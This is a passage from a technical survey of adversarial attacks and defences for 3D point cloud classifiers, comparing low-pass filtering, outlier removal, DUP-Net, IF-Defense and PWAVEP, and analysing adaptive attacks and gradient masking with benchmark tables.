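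Naderi and colleagues do not report a direct test of augmentation, which would train the same network for the same number of steps on the original shapes plus copies with random points or patches removed. Their experiment with different values of S is the nearest substitute. At S = 100 the copies go through the same projection and duplication but are hardly smoothed, because the filter keeps 95% of the amplitude at degree 31. For PointNet on ModelNet40, robust accuracy generally rises from S = 0, peaks at S = 20 and falls at 50 and 100. Under Drop-200, however, it peaks at S = 8 and rises again at S = 20.

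The fall at S = 50 and 100 suggests that smoothing itself contributes. Naderi and colleagues tried no values between 12 and 20 or between 20 and 50, so their results locate the best value only roughly. They also chose S using attacks on the same test shapes they report results on. This tends to make the chosen value look better than it is for PointNet on ModelNet40, so the other networks and datasets are a fairer test.

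When S = 0, every smoothed copy is a sphere, and only the directions of its points distinguish one object from another. Adding these copies to the training set still raised clean accuracy. It's hard to attribute that gain to better learning of the low band. It could instead come from longer training or from doubling the number of training clouds.

### Which network the attacks were computed on

Robust accuracy depends on whether the attacker optimised the perturbation against the ordinary network or the retrained one. Attacks often transfer poorly, so a retrained network may resist a perturbation simply because the attacker designed that perturbation for the ordinary network's weights. Naderi and colleagues write that they fed the attacks to the "pre-train victim model" and reproduced them "for each model", which could mean each of the three architectures or each separately trained network.

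Their results for adversarial training suggest that they attacked the ordinary version of each architecture and reused the altered shapes. Shift-L2 has no fixed limit on perturbation size, so when run directly against a network, it would normally keep enlarging the perturbation until it succeeded. A network with no filter in front of it should therefore end up near 0% accuracy. PointNet, however, reached 43.28% after training on Shift-L2 attacks and 84.83% with PAGN. The corresponding figure for DGCNN, 13.21%, is low enough to be consistent with either direct attacks or reused shapes.

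Naderi and colleagues describe no attack that takes the filter into account, so all these tests are static. The range of attacks is also narrow, with all six coming from three papers published between 2018 and 2020. Ji and colleagues say that testing defences against only a few early attacks is common in this field, and they criticise it. Naderi and colleagues mention two attacks that work in the graph frequency domain, AOF and GSDA, but did not test their defence against them.

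### A defence matched to one attack

Liu and colleagues use the graph Fourier transform instead of spherical harmonics, and a hard cut-off instead of Gaussian weights. They train each network from scratch on a mix of original shapes and low-pass filtered copies, then give it only the low-frequency part of each attacked point cloud. They describe no outlier removal, so the defence is easier to interpret than LPF2. They report little change in accuracy on clean shapes.

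The strength of their filter is unclear. They write that it removes the middle and high bands, which they define as every frequency from 100 upwards, but the formula they refer to keeps everything below 400. Noise spread evenly over all 1,024 frequencies would keep 31% of its L2 size with a cut-off of 100 and 63% with a cut-off of 400.

They tested the defence on ModelNet40 shapes that the networks classified correctly before the attack. Without the defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. With it, the success rates were as follows.

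| Attack | PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoA3 | 64.85% | 69.33% | 70.61% |
| GSDA | 38.26% | 40.12% | 34.49% |
| GSDA++ | 12.58% | 8.87% | 11.25% |

The defence stops most GSDA++ attacks because GSDA++ penalises changes to the low-pass version of a cloud, and the defended network receives only a low-pass version. Filtering therefore removes nearly all of the perturbation. If the penalised change were zero, and the defender used the same graph and cut-off, the attacked and original shapes would be identical after filtering. The attack could then succeed only on shapes that the network misclassified anyway. In practice, the penalty discourages low-band changes without preventing them, and the defender has to build the graph from the attacked points, which may explain why some attacks still succeed.

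GeoA3 has no such penalty, and enough of its perturbation survives the filter to fool the networks on about two-thirds of the shapes.

The three attacks rank in the opposite order against other defences. The table shows Liu and colleagues' attack success rates (in %) on PointNet.

| Defence | GeoA3 | GSDA | GSDA++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of points | 67.61 | 81.03 | 83.88 |
| Outlier removal, 10% of points | 31.58 | 72.53 | 74.28 |
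| Outlier removal, 20% of points | 11.71 | 27.78 | 29.31 |
| IF-Defense | 38.72 | 50.26 | 53.64 |
| Low-pass training and filtering | 64.85 | 38.26 | 12.58 |

An attacker who can choose among these attacks would use GeoA3 against the low-pass defence and succeed 64.85% of the time. GSDA++ is the best choice against both IF-Defense, where it succeeds 53.64% of the time, and the removal of a fifth of the points, where it succeeds 29.31% of the time. Removing that many points could lower clean accuracy, which Liu and colleagues do not report for that defence. Even so, the low-pass defence looks strong only against attacks that mainly change high frequencies.

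Liu and colleagues also do not specify whether they computed these attacks against the ordinary networks or the retrained ones. If they used the ordinary networks, poor transfer could account for part of the drop. It would not easily explain the difference between attacks, because GSDA++ transferred better than GeoA3 between every pair of architectures they tried. If retraining alone were stopping the attacks, GSDA++ should have remained more effective than GeoA3, so the filter is more likely the reason GSDA++ fails. Testing the retrained networks without the filter, and the ordinary networks with it, would separate the effects of retraining and filtering.

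AOF would be a harder test than any of these three attacks, because its low-pass shapes are also meant to fool the network. Liu and colleagues tested AOF against six other defences on PointNet, and it succeeded between 12.78% and 64.29% of the time, but they report no result for AOF against their own defence.

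## Filtering the shape before it is classified

LPF-Defense and the defence of Liu and colleagues require retraining the classifier. Purification instead alters each shape just before classification. The purification methods researchers test most often are statistical outlier removal, DUP-Net and IF-Defense. Each smooths the shape in some way without computing a spectrum. PWAVEP, from 2026, works in the frequency domain and filters only points that look suspicious, so it can help show whether a defence has to remove all fine detail or only part of it.

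### Outlier removal

Statistical outlier removal (SOR) comes from the cleaning of laser scans. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *DUP-Net*, use it as a defence. For each point they compute $d_i$, the average distance to its k nearest neighbours. They then take the mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation σ of these values over the whole cloud, and keep a point only if

$$d_i<\bar d+\alpha\,\sigma$$

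They set k = 2 and α = 1.1. For 1,024 points scattered at random over a sphere of radius 1, $\bar d$ is about 0.069 and σ about 0.027, so the threshold is near 0.10. A typical point has to rise about 0.07 above the surface before SOR deletes it. SOR therefore deletes a point that an attacker moves by 0.5, but if the attacker moves every point by 0.01, it deletes mostly the same points as it would without the attack.

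Statistical outlier removal (SOR) responds more to the size of a local irregularity than to its frequency. It removes isolated points, which have components at every frequency, but leaves fine jitter and smooth deformations in place.

On PointNet, statistical outlier removal (SOR) raised accuracy under an L2 shifting attack from 0.7% to 81.4%. Deleting 500 points at random raised it to 64.7%, which means much of the benefit doesn't depend on which points are deleted. The kNN attack can evade SOR. *IF-Defense* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2020) reports that PointConv with SOR scored 79.25% under the shifting attack but only 26.13% under kNN.

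### DUP-Net

DUP-Net runs SOR and then PU-Net, a neural network that multiplies the number of points in a sparse cloud by two or four. PU-Net learns from clean shapes to place points near the surface without bunching them together, which evens out some of the remaining roughness. Zhou and colleagues tested the two steps separately with PointNet on ModelNet40 and measured these accuracies (in %).

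| Attack | No defence | SOR | PU-Net alone | DUP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift, L2 | 0.7 | 81.4 | 23.9 | 84.5 |
| Add, Hausdorff | 12.7 | 59.8 | 17.6 | 62.7 |
| Drop 200 points | 39.1 | 36.8 | 48.1 | 43.7 |

SOR provides nearly all of DUP-Net's protection against shifted and added points. Against dropped points, SOR hurts because it deletes still more of the shape, and only the upsampling helps. That help is limited because the upsampling adds new points near the surviving ones. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an airplane that lost its nose to a drop attack is still missing it after DUP-Net is applied.

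DUP-Net also works poorly with some classifiers. Under the shifting attack, DGCNN scored 42.67% with DUP-Net, compared with 76.50% with SOR alone. Wu and colleagues explain that DUP-Net makes the cloud much denser, which changes the neighbourhoods that DGCNN relies on.

### IF-Defense

IF-Defense also starts with SOR, then moves the remaining points towards an estimate of the original surface. One network summarises the cloud as a code z. Another, $f(z,x)$, gives the probability that location x lies inside the object. Both networks learn from clean shapes. The method takes the surface to be where the probability equals τ = 0.2, and adjusts the points in 200 steps to reduce

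$$\sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(f(z,x_i),\tau\big)\;-\;\lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\in \mathrm{kNN}(i)}\|x_i-x_j\|\,e^{-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/h^2}$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the probability at the point equals τ, so this term pulls points onto the surface. The other term separates points that nearly coincide (with five neighbours, h = 0.03 and λ = 500).

Because f is continuous, the estimated surface is locally smooth, and pulling points onto it removes high-frequency displacements into or out of the surface. The spacing term can also correct points that an attacker moved along the surface, which the filter in LPF-Defense cannot do.

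An earlier variant of IF-Defense built a mesh from the estimated surface and sampled new points from it. This removed the legs of a chair, and PointNet then classified the chair as a monitor. The version that moves points kept the legs. Where the network finds no surface, f is almost constant and the first term gives the points no direction to move in, so they stay where they are. For the same reason, IF-Defense probably removes the least perturbation from thin parts.

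Attacks that deform the whole shape are harder to undo. The table gives accuracies (in %) on ModelNet40 under two attacks. AdvPC is designed to shift points so that the attack still works after another network reconstructs the shape, and LG-GAN deforms the shape with a generative network.

| Defence | AdvPC: PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN | LG-GAN: PointNet | PointNet++ | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
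| None | 0.00 | 0.56 | 9.23 | 4.40 | 10.12 | 15.41 |
| SOR | 75.45 | 66.26 | 56.49 | 34.90 | 11.11 | 30.82 |
| DUP-Net | 77.55 | 64.76 | 29.38 | 35.81 | 14.76 | 21.38 |
| IF-Defense | 80.72 | 77.06 | 79.14 | 48.11 | 17.52 | 50.70 |

LG-GAN also changes shapes more than AdvPC does, with Chamfer distances about four to eight times as large, so frequency alone does not explain its success.

Wu and colleagues found that IF-Defense lowered accuracy on unaltered shapes by up to 5%, so they trained the classifiers in these tests on both original and restored shapes.

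IF-Defense also seems to depend on the kind of shape its surface network learned from. The supplement to *APC*, a paper on another purification method, reports tests on ScanObjectNN objects with their background included. Averaged over seven attacks on PointNet, accuracy was 44.1% with IF-Defense, 67.5% with SOR and 70.1% with DUP-Net. Naderi and colleagues had measured about 75% for IF-Defense on ScanObjectNN under attacks that move or add points. Background points and differences in how the surface network was trained could both contribute to the gap between the two IF-Defense results.

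The same supplement reports results for PD-LTS, a denoising network not designed as a defence. With PD-LTS applied, PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 was 83.9% under the L2 shifting attack, but 7.3% under kNN and 8.5% under HiT-ADV. A network that removes ordinary noise may therefore leave intact an attack that follows the shape.

### Spectral graph wavelets

Unlike most patterns in the graph Fourier transform, a spectral graph wavelet is concentrated around one point. It covers a limited range of frequencies. Li and colleagues obtain wavelets from a function $g_s$ that is zero at frequency 0, rises over a band of frequencies and falls towards zero again. The scale s determines the band:

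$$T_s=U\,g_s(\Lambda)\,U^{\top}\qquad\qquad \psi_{s,i}=(T_s v)_i$$

Here Λ is the diagonal matrix of eigenvalues. The coefficient $\psi_{s,i}$ measures how much the coordinate list v varies around point i at scale s. A separate low-pass function gives coefficients for the overall shape, and an inverse transform rebuilds the cloud from both sets.

The eight-point ring shows why this is local. A simple band-pass operator is

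$$T=L-\tfrac14L^2$$

The wavelet multiplies the ring's five frequencies by 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. If one point rises by 0.141, the wavelet coefficient is 0.071 at that point, −0.035 at the two points two links away and 0 at the other five. The Fourier coefficients of the same change do not directly show which point moved.

PWAVEP uses the "Mexican hat" wavelet, named after its central peak and surrounding trough. It can approximate $g_s$ with a polynomial in the Laplacian to avoid computing all the eigenvectors. Li and colleagues recommend a degree of 30 to 50. The approximation sometimes gave better accuracy than the exact calculation, possibly because it follows the attacked shape's graph less closely.

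### How PWAVEP selects and filters points

PWAVEP needs no training and no clean shapes, but it does need the classifier's gradients. It gives each point a score:

$$S_i=\sum_{s=S/2}^{S}\left\|\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial\psi_{s,i}}\right\|+\beta\,(d_i-\bar d)^2$$

The sum covers the high-frequency half of the S scales. The loss $\mathcal L$ combines the classifier's error with a small term for the size of its internal features. The defender doesn't know the true class, so the loss uses the classifier's predicted class instead. After a successful attack that prediction is wrong, and the gradient is largest at the coefficients that affect it most. The last term, with β = 1, uses the average distance to neighbours, as SOR does, but it squares the difference, so unusually crowded points also score highly.

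PWAVEP then treats the points according to rank. For a cloud of 1,024 points, the steps are as follows.

1. The 10 highest-scoring points (1%) are marked for deletion.
2. For each of the next 92 points (9%), PWAVEP finds the high-frequency scale with the largest gradient and sets the point's coefficient at that scale to zero.
3. It rebuilds the cloud with the inverse transform and deletes the 10 marked points.

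The other 90% of the points keep their coefficients, but those near a filtered point still move slightly because the wavelets overlap. The percentages are fixed, so PWAVEP also deletes and filters points on unaltered shapes.

### Results against the strongest rivals

Li and colleagues tested four classifiers, including CurveNet, which groups points along curves. Of the five attacks, SI-ADV is designed to preserve the object's shape and Eidos to be hard to see. Each cell in the table gives PWAVEP's accuracy (in %), then the best rival's accuracy and a letter identifying that rival: F for a low-pass graph Fourier filter; C for PointCVaR, which deletes suspicious points; A for Ada3Diff, which uses a diffusion model; and S for SOR.

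| Classifier | Eidos | GeoA3 | GSDA | HiT-ADV | SI-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ModelNet40** | | | | | |
| CurveNet | 87.95 / 88.60 A | 82.63 / 82.35 A | 87.62 / 88.35 F | 82.51 / 81.99 C | 85.42 / 78.66 F |
| DGCNN | 82.30 / 86.76 A | 74.45 / 78.86 A | 87.10 / 86.83 C | 77.02 / 76.24 C | 74.45 / 75.74 A |
| PointNet | 83.77 / 82.69 C | 80.24 / 75.66 C | 76.85 / 78.06 F | 66.49 / 65.60 C | 75.50 / 68.35 F |
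| PointNet++ | 89.81 / 88.97 A | 85.10 / 80.88 A | 89.05 / 84.04 F | 82.07 / 81.01 C | 83.68 / 78.43 F |
| **ShapeNet** | | | | | |
| CurveNet | 97.35 / 96.84 C | 97.03 / 96.86 C | 97.92 / 97.97 F | 72.89 / 76.20 C | 97.74 / 97.19 C |
| DGCNN | 96.12 / 95.77 A | 93.72 / 95.22 A | 97.13 / 97.10 F | 78.26 / 77.39 A | 95.53 / 92.95 F |
| PointNet | 96.85 / 96.30 F | 90.25 / 88.19 F | 97.15 / 96.86 F | 79.67 / 78.22 S | 94.43 / 94.11 F |
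| PointNet++ | 98.08 / 97.74 C | 96.10 / 97.75 C | 98.12 / 97.77 C | 86.46 / 86.70 C | 98.68 / 97.22 C |

PWAVEP is best in 29 of the 40 cells, so Li and colleagues' claim that it consistently beats other methods is too strong. Many of its leads are under one percentage point. Ada3Diff is ahead by more than four points in two DGCNN cells, though it needs training. Li and colleagues wrote their own version of Ada3Diff because the original code wasn't available. The attacks were not adapted to counter PWAVEP.

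### Does all the fine detail have to go?

The low-pass filter removes every graph pattern with an eigenvalue above 0.67 from the whole shape. PointCVaR deletes selected points and does no frequency filtering. PWAVEP combines selection, deletion and filtering, so its lead over each of the other two methods helps separate the effects of these steps. The table shows these leads in percentage points, averaged over the eight combinations of classifier and dataset.

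| Attack | Lead over low-pass filter | Lead over PointCVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Eidos | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| GeoA3 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| GSDA | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| HiT-ADV | 9.3 | 0.9 |
| SI-ADV | 3.1 | 5.5 |

PWAVEP beats the low-pass filter in 35 of 40 cases while keeping most of the fine detail, so a defence against these attacks doesn't have to remove all of it. But half of PWAVEP's total advantage over the filter comes from the HiT-ADV attack, where PointCVaR, which only deletes points, does almost as well. Choosing the right points to delete probably matters more there than using wavelets. PWAVEP leads PointCVaR by more under SI-ADV and GeoA3, so filtering seems to improve on deletion alone against those attacks.

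The comparison is somewhat unfair to low-pass filtering. The filter has a hard cut-off, which causes ripples, and the classifiers weren't trained on smoothed shapes. Unlike PWAVEP and PointCVaR, the filter also doesn't use the classifier's gradients. Li and colleagues don't report results for a gradual filter.

The distance measurements suggest that a defence can work without restoring the original shape. When SI-ADV attacked DGCNN, it moved ModelNet40 shapes a Chamfer distance of 0.00152 from the originals. PWAVEP reduced this distance by only 6%, to 0.00143, but raised accuracy from 0.18% to 74.45%. The low-pass filter increased the distance to 0.00271 and still raised accuracy to 75.68%. A modest further change seems to disrupt these perturbations, even if it takes the shape further from the original.

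### What the ablations add

An ablation removes or varies one part of a method to find out how much that part contributes. Li and colleagues report that accuracy fell when they left out the gradient score, the distance score, the filtering or the deletion.

Of the settings varied, filtering strength affected PWAVEP's accuracy most. Accuracy was highest when the selected coefficients were set to zero, and it fell steadily as more of each coefficient was kept. The PWAVEP paper takes this as evidence that these coefficients carry most of the adversarial noise. Because PWAVEP chooses coefficients partly by their influence on the classifier's output, the result supports the selection method as a whole but doesn't show that high frequencies generally carry the noise.

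For PointNet under the SI-ADV attack, deleting about 1% of the points and filtering about 9% worked best. Deleting many more points lowered accuracy and distorted the shape further. The Mexican hat wavelet performed as well as or better than the smoother Meyer wavelet. No single internal layer of PointNet was best for the feature term in the loss.

If the defender can't obtain gradients, PWAVEP can estimate them by querying the classifier repeatedly. Using these estimates lowered accuracy by 5.24% on average, and by up to 18.99% for PointNet++.

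PWAVEP also did better than PointCVaR against attacks that add points. On ModelNet40, DGCNN's accuracy was 87.25% with PWAVEP and 84.24% with PointCVaR, and PointNet's was 91.06% and 88.57%. PointNet's 91.06% is higher than the accuracy usually reported for it on unaltered ModelNet40 shapes, so Li and colleagues probably tested only shapes that it classified correctly before the attack. That would raise their accuracies relative to studies that use the whole test set.

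### The 2023 benchmark

Ji and colleagues compared defences before PWAVEP existed. They ran 11 untargeted attacks on their own PointNet and tested the resulting adversarial examples on eight separately trained classifiers. Attacks that shifted points could move each coordinate by at most 0.16. The average accuracies were as follows.

| Defence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| SOR, hybrid training and surface reconstruction together | 83.45% |
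| Hybrid training | 79.35% |
| IF-Defense | 78.40% |
| SOR | 75.19% |
| No defence | 67.06% |

Hybrid training is adversarial training on a mixture of added, dropped and shifted points. The best defence therefore combined purification with retraining.

The order of the middle rows is uncertain. For four of the eight classifiers, hybrid training and IF-Defense have identical accuracies under both kNN and AdvPC, which suggests a copying error. A smaller table in the same paper also puts IF-Defense below SOR under SI-ADV (43.76% against 59.12%), but the full ranking puts IF-Defense ahead for PointNet under that attack.

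The benchmark also found that some defences give lower accuracy than no defence under certain attacks. Averaged over the eight classifiers, SOR raised accuracy by 20.2 percentage points under kNN, 8.0 under AOF and 2.8 under GeoA3, but lowered it by 3.5 under the drop attack, where accuracy fell for every classifier. IF-Defense lowered accuracy for seven of the eight under the L2 shifting attack.

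Ji and colleagues explain that many older attacks barely affect a classifier other than the one they were computed on. The filter then has little damage to repair, but it still distorts the shape. In a stronger case that Zhou and colleagues reported in 2018, DGCNN correctly classified 91.2% of shapes carrying an L2 shifting attack computed on PointNet, but only 40.7% after DUP-Net had processed them.

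### Newer attacks on the older filters

Attack papers from 2025 and 2026 still use SOR, DUP-Net and IF-Defense as standard tests. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents MAT-Adv, an attack that represents a shape as 128 spheres that fit inside it. It changes the spheres' centres, radii and learned features, then generates 1,024 new points from them. This tends to change the shape in a coordinated way instead of moving points independently.

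The table gives attack success rates (in %) for PointNet on ModelNet10. 3D-Adv is Xiang and colleagues' attack, and PF-Attack splits its perturbation into parts that it optimises together.

| Attack | No defence | SOR | DUP-Net | IF-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv | 100.00 | 5.73 | 4.30 | 2.53 |
| kNN | 90.53 | 38.00 | 23.79 | 7.93 |
| AdvPC | 99.89 | 40.09 | 25.44 | 8.26 |
| AOF | 99.42 | 81.72 | 74.45 | 26.98 |
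| PF-Attack | 83.81 | 59.69 | 55.62 | 41.85 |
| MAT-Adv | 88.77 | 76.21 | 75.44 | 55.62 |

SOR stops nearly all 3D-Adv attacks but few AOF or MAT-Adv attacks, as expected if it mainly removes isolated points. IF-Defense does much better against AOF. Its surface network was trained on undamaged objects, so it may correct some changes to the overall shape in addition to smoothing the surface.

The attack in this test could change coordinates by up to 0.45, almost half the radius of a typical normalised object. Tang and colleagues measured how visible their changes were only at a smaller limit, 0.18, so the success rates may not apply to attacks that people would fail to notice.

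The filters also help when the attacker doesn't have the target network. On ShapeNet objects, MAT-Adv shapes computed on PointNet fooled an undefended PointNet++ 54.11% of the time. The rate fell to 17.70% with SOR, 17.91% with DUP-Net and 12.52% with IF-Defense.

Results for other recent attacks are similar. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (2026) restricts perturbations to a small set of directions. SOR, DUP-Net, random point removal and adversarial training all reduced the attack's success on PointNet. It still outperformed the other attacks under every defense except SOR, where the attack from *Towards a 3D Transfer-based Black-box Attack via Critical Feature Guidance* (2025) did slightly better. *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack* (2025) deforms objects through a surrounding cage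 and tests the result against DUP-Net and IF-Defense. Neither MAT-Adv nor the compact-subspace attack was tested against a spectral filter such as PWAVEP in these experiments.

### Meshes

Smoothing defences for mesh classifiers appear to be rare, and most work on meshes concerns attacks. Meshes are easier to smooth than point clouds, so technical difficulty is unlikely to be the reason.

Some mesh attacks already include smoothing. *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (2021) alters the mesh while penalising roughness, long edges and distance from the original vertices. The paper reports that point cloud defences work poorly against clouds sampled from these meshes, and that the meshes also fool MeshNet, a mesh classifier, in a black-box test. The attack's roughness penalty uses the Laplacian, so a filter based on the same operator would have little left to remove.

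## Attackers who know about the filter

Nearly all the accuracies given so far for filtering defences come from static attacks. An adaptive attacker can include the filter when computing the perturbation and look for one that still fools the classifier after smoothing.

Static tests also make filters look more effective than they are. Four of the six attacks in the LPF-Defense tests (Shift-L2, Add-CD, Add-HD and kNN) search for the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong. The altered shape ends up just past the point where the answer changes, so almost any further disturbance can change it back, whatever frequencies it affects. In *PointDP*, Sun, Nie and colleagues (2022) argue that such attacks suit an attacker who wants to stay hidden but are a poor test of a defence.

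They retested IF-Defense with a fixed-budget attack, which can change each coordinate by up to 0.05. The attack was still static, but with IF-Defense, DGCNN scored only 52.9% and PointNet 66.4%. Naderi and colleagues had measured 85.49% and 86.31% for the same version of IF-Defense under Shift-L2.

### Gradient masking

Most attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small shift most increases the classifier's error. Some defences hide this gradient without removing the weakness, which is called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation. For example, if a defence rounds every coordinate to the nearest 0.05, a tiny shift usually leaves the rounded cloud unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. A shift of 0.05 still reaches the classifier in full. Random steps cause a similar problem for the attacker, because a gradient computed in one run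 may not work in the next.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described the problem for image classifiers. *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) reports that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found most defences of the time relied on obfuscated gradients. Attackers can get around such defences with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They run the real defence forwards, but compute the gradient as if a smooth substitute had taken its place. If the defence rounds coordinates, the substitute can leave them unchanged. If the defence includes random steps, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) defeated ME-Net, an image defence similar in design to DUP-Net.

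One sign of masking is that attacks that don't use gradients do more damage than attacks that do. *PointDP* reports such a case for adversarially trained networks, again with a limit of 0.05 per coordinate. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes repeated steps along the gradient and moves the shape back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. AutoAttack is a stronger relative of PGD. SPSA and Nattack are the attacks without gradients, and they only query the network. PCT is a transformer for point clouds. The figures are accuracies in %.

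| Attack | Uses gradients | PointNet | DGCNN | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Yes | 52.1 | 67.4 | 51.3 |
| AutoAttack | Yes | 40.5 | 56.4 | 47.2 |
| SPSA | No | 56.7 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Nattack | No | 55.1 | 5.4 | 6.5 |

DGCNN is the most robust of the three under PGD, but Nattack reduces its accuracy to 5.4%. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the step that finds each point's nearest neighbours. The gradient passes through the chosen neighbours but doesn't capture how moving a point would change which neighbours are chosen. PointNet has no such step, and the query attacks do no better on it than PGD.

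A graph Fourier filter also begins by finding nearest neighbours, so a gradient attack through it can fail because of masking even if the filter offers no real protection.

### What a hard cut-off costs the attacker

For a hard cut-off, it is possible to work out how much an adaptive attacker loses. Let $F$ be the filter that keeps the $b$ lowest patterns and deletes the rest. Assume for now that $F$ is fixed, whatever the attacker does to the points. The filter is linear, so a perturbation $\delta$ reaches the classifier as $F\delta$:

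$$f\big(F(x+\delta)\big)=f(Fx+F\delta)$$

Deleting patterns can't make a perturbation larger, so $F\delta$ is a low-band change with an L2 size of at most ε. In the other direction, an attacker who wants a particular low-band change $z$ within the budget can submit $z$ itself, because the filter leaves it untouched. If $\ell$ is the classifier's error, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(F(x+\delta)\big)=\max_{\substack{\|z\|\le\varepsilon\\ Fz=z}}\ell(Fx+z)$$

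Attacking the filtered system is the same as attacking the unfiltered classifier at the smoothed shape $Fx$, with the same budget but only low-frequency changes. The filter removes the high-frequency directions but doesn't reduce how far the attacker can move in the low-frequency ones.

For small changes, the error rises by about $g\cdot z$, where $g$ is the gradient at $Fx$. An attacker free to use every frequency gains $\varepsilon\|g\|$. An attacker limited to the low band does best by following the low-band part of the gradient, $Fg$, and gains

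$$\varepsilon\|Fg\|$$

A static attacker does worse than an adaptive one. Suppose the gradient $g$ is the same at the original and the smoothed shape. The static attacker uses the whole budget $\varepsilon$ along $g$, and the filter then removes the high-band part, leaving a gain of $\varepsilon\|Fg\|^2/\|g\|$. If $\rho=\|Fg\|/\|g\|$, the static attack keeps a fraction $\rho^2$ of the unfiltered gain, while the adaptive attack keeps $\rho$.

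| Squared gradient in the band kept | Static attack keeps | Adaptive attack keeps | Budget that offsets the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 1,024 frequencies, 100 kept | 9.8% | 31% | 3.2 times |
| Even over 1,024 frequencies, 400 kept | 39% | 62.5% | 1.6 times |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 1.05 times |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 10 times |

In the top row, the filter reduces the attack's strength tenfold in a static test, but only by about two-thirds when the attacker adapts to it. In the third row, where the gradient is mostly low-band, the filter barely helps.

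In the eight-point ring example, a filter can stop a static attack but fail against an adaptive one. Suppose one unit of either the slow cosine wave or the alternating change lowers the correct class's margin by 1. The margin is 0.09 and the L2 budget is 0.1. Without a filter, the attacker splits the budget equally between the two patterns, lowers the margin by 0.141 and succeeds. A filter that deletes the alternating change halves this reduction to 0.071, so the static attack fails. An adaptive attacker puts the whole budget into the slow wave, lowers the margin by 0.1 and succeeds.

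The important unknown for real shape classifiers is ρ. AOF and the band-limited mesh attacks succeed with mostly or entirely low-band changes, so ρ is not zero for the networks they fooled. Retraining on smoothed shapes changes the gradient, but nothing in the training makes its low-band part small. The retrained network has to recognise objects from the low band, so it may become more sensitive there.

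### Where the calculation stops applying

The formula for the gain is a first-order approximation, so it misses curvature that an attack taking hundreds of steps can exploit. The calculation also leaves out the classifier's margin at the smoothed shape. If smoothing removes detail that supported the right answer, the attacker starts closer to success and needs less gain.

The filter's effect also depends on whether the attacker has an L2 budget. Suppose a network responds only to the height of one point on the ring, and the attacker has an L-infinity budget that allows every height to change by up to 0.01. Without a filter, the attacker can move that point's height by 0.01. A hard cut-off that keeps only the zero- and one-wave patterns mixes the heights of all eight points into each output, so an attacker who chooses the right sign for each shift can move the filtered height by 0.0146. The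 filter makes this attack 46% stronger, whereas under an L2 budget it would make the attack 39% weaker.

Gradual filters follow the same rule, with each gradient component multiplied by the filter's weight for that component. If the gradient were spread evenly over degrees 0 to 31, an adaptive attacker who changes only the radii would keep 61% of the gain against LPF-Defense at S = 20.

The weakest assumption is that $F$ is fixed. In practice the defender builds the graph from the attacked points, so the filter depends on the shape it receives:

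$$d\big(F(x)\,x\big)=F(x)\,dx+dF(x)\,x$$

Because of the extra term, the attacker can also disturb the patterns themselves. A small change to the filter can have a large effect because it acts on the whole shape, not only on the perturbation. A cloud of 1,024 points, each at distance 1 from the centre, has an L2 size of 32. If an attacker could rotate the retained patterns enough to change $F$ by 0.01, the filtered cloud could move by up to 0.32. Experiments are needed to test whether such changes help fool a classifier. The ordinary gradient won't capture all of them, because the set of neighbours changes in jumps.

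### The attacks on DUP-Net and GvG-PointNet++

In 2020, Sun and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on two point cloud defences. One of them, DUP-Net, removes outliers and then upsamples the cloud. An attacker can compute gradients directly through the upsampling network, which is differentiable, but not through outlier removal, because each point is either kept or deleted. Sun and colleagues handled outlier removal with an approach similar to BPDA. At each step of the attack, they ran the removal and computed the gradient as if the selection of remaining points were fixed.

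They attacked a PointNet trained on ModelNet40 with a targeted attack that minimises L2 distance. The middle columns give accuracy in %.

| Attack computed against | PointNet | PointNet with upsampling | Full DUP-Net | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3 | 87.5 | 86.3 | 0 |
| PointNet | 0.0 | 23.9 | 84.5 | 0.77 |
| PointNet with upsampling | 2.3 | 0.0 | 74.7 | 0.71 |
| Full DUP-Net | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.62 |

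The second row uses the attack setup from DUP-Net's own paper, against which the defence kept 84.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to zero when the attack included the whole defence. This attack needed perturbations 2.1 times as large, but Sun and colleagues judged them almost impossible for people to notice.

PGD was also effective. When each coordinate could change by 0.01, DUP-Net kept 5.4% accuracy and PointNet without any defence kept 7.1%. Shifts that small are far below the size at which outlier removal reacts. (Sun and colleagues call these PGD attacks naive in one place and adaptive in another, so it is unclear whether the gradients passed through the defence.)

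GvG-PointNet++ has its defence built into the network. Each local feature predicts the centre of the whole object, and the network discards any feature whose prediction is more than 0.08 from the true centre. The original evaluation used only an attack designed to raise the classification error, and the discarding step blocked much of the gradient. Sun and colleagues tried two other attacks. One raised the classification error while keeping the centre predictions accurate, so that the network would keep using the damaged features. The other only made the centre predictions inaccurate, so that the network would discard too many features to recognise the object. These are the accuracies (in %) at some of the perturbation budgets.

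| What the attack targets | Per-coordinate limit 0.01 | Per-coordinate limit 0.05 | L2 limit 0.08 | L2 limit 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error only | 30.6 | 5.4 | 25.2 | 15.4 |
| Both | 20.1 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Centre predictions only | 17.9 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 2.7 |

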